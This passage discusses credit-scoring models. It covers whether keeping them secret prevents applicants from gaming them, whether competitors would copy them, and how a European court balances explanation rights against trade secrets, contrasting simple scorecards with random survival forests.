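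Keeping a credit-scoring model secret only partly protects it from gaming. An applicant refused for having too few accounts knows to open more, even if the refusal letter doesn't say how many are needed. FICO already publishes rough weights for its main score, including 35% for payment history and 30% for amounts owed. These weights give people a general idea of how to behave, but nobody could use them to calculate a score or find an error in one.

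The second objection is that competitors would copy a published model. This is a stronger argument for a company that sells scores than for a bank, which makes its money from lending. It also applies to black boxes, since a competitor can imitate any model it can query enough times. A simple model also need not be published. A lender can use a simple scorecard internally, work out exact reasons from it and keep the points secret.

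The European court took a similar approach to the conflict between explanation and secrecy. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the applicant may see. National law can't give trade secrets automatic priority. An authority that receives a scorecard can recalculate the applicant's score and check the stated reasons by hand, but to do the same with a random survival forest it needs the software, the applicant's data and someone who can run new predictions.
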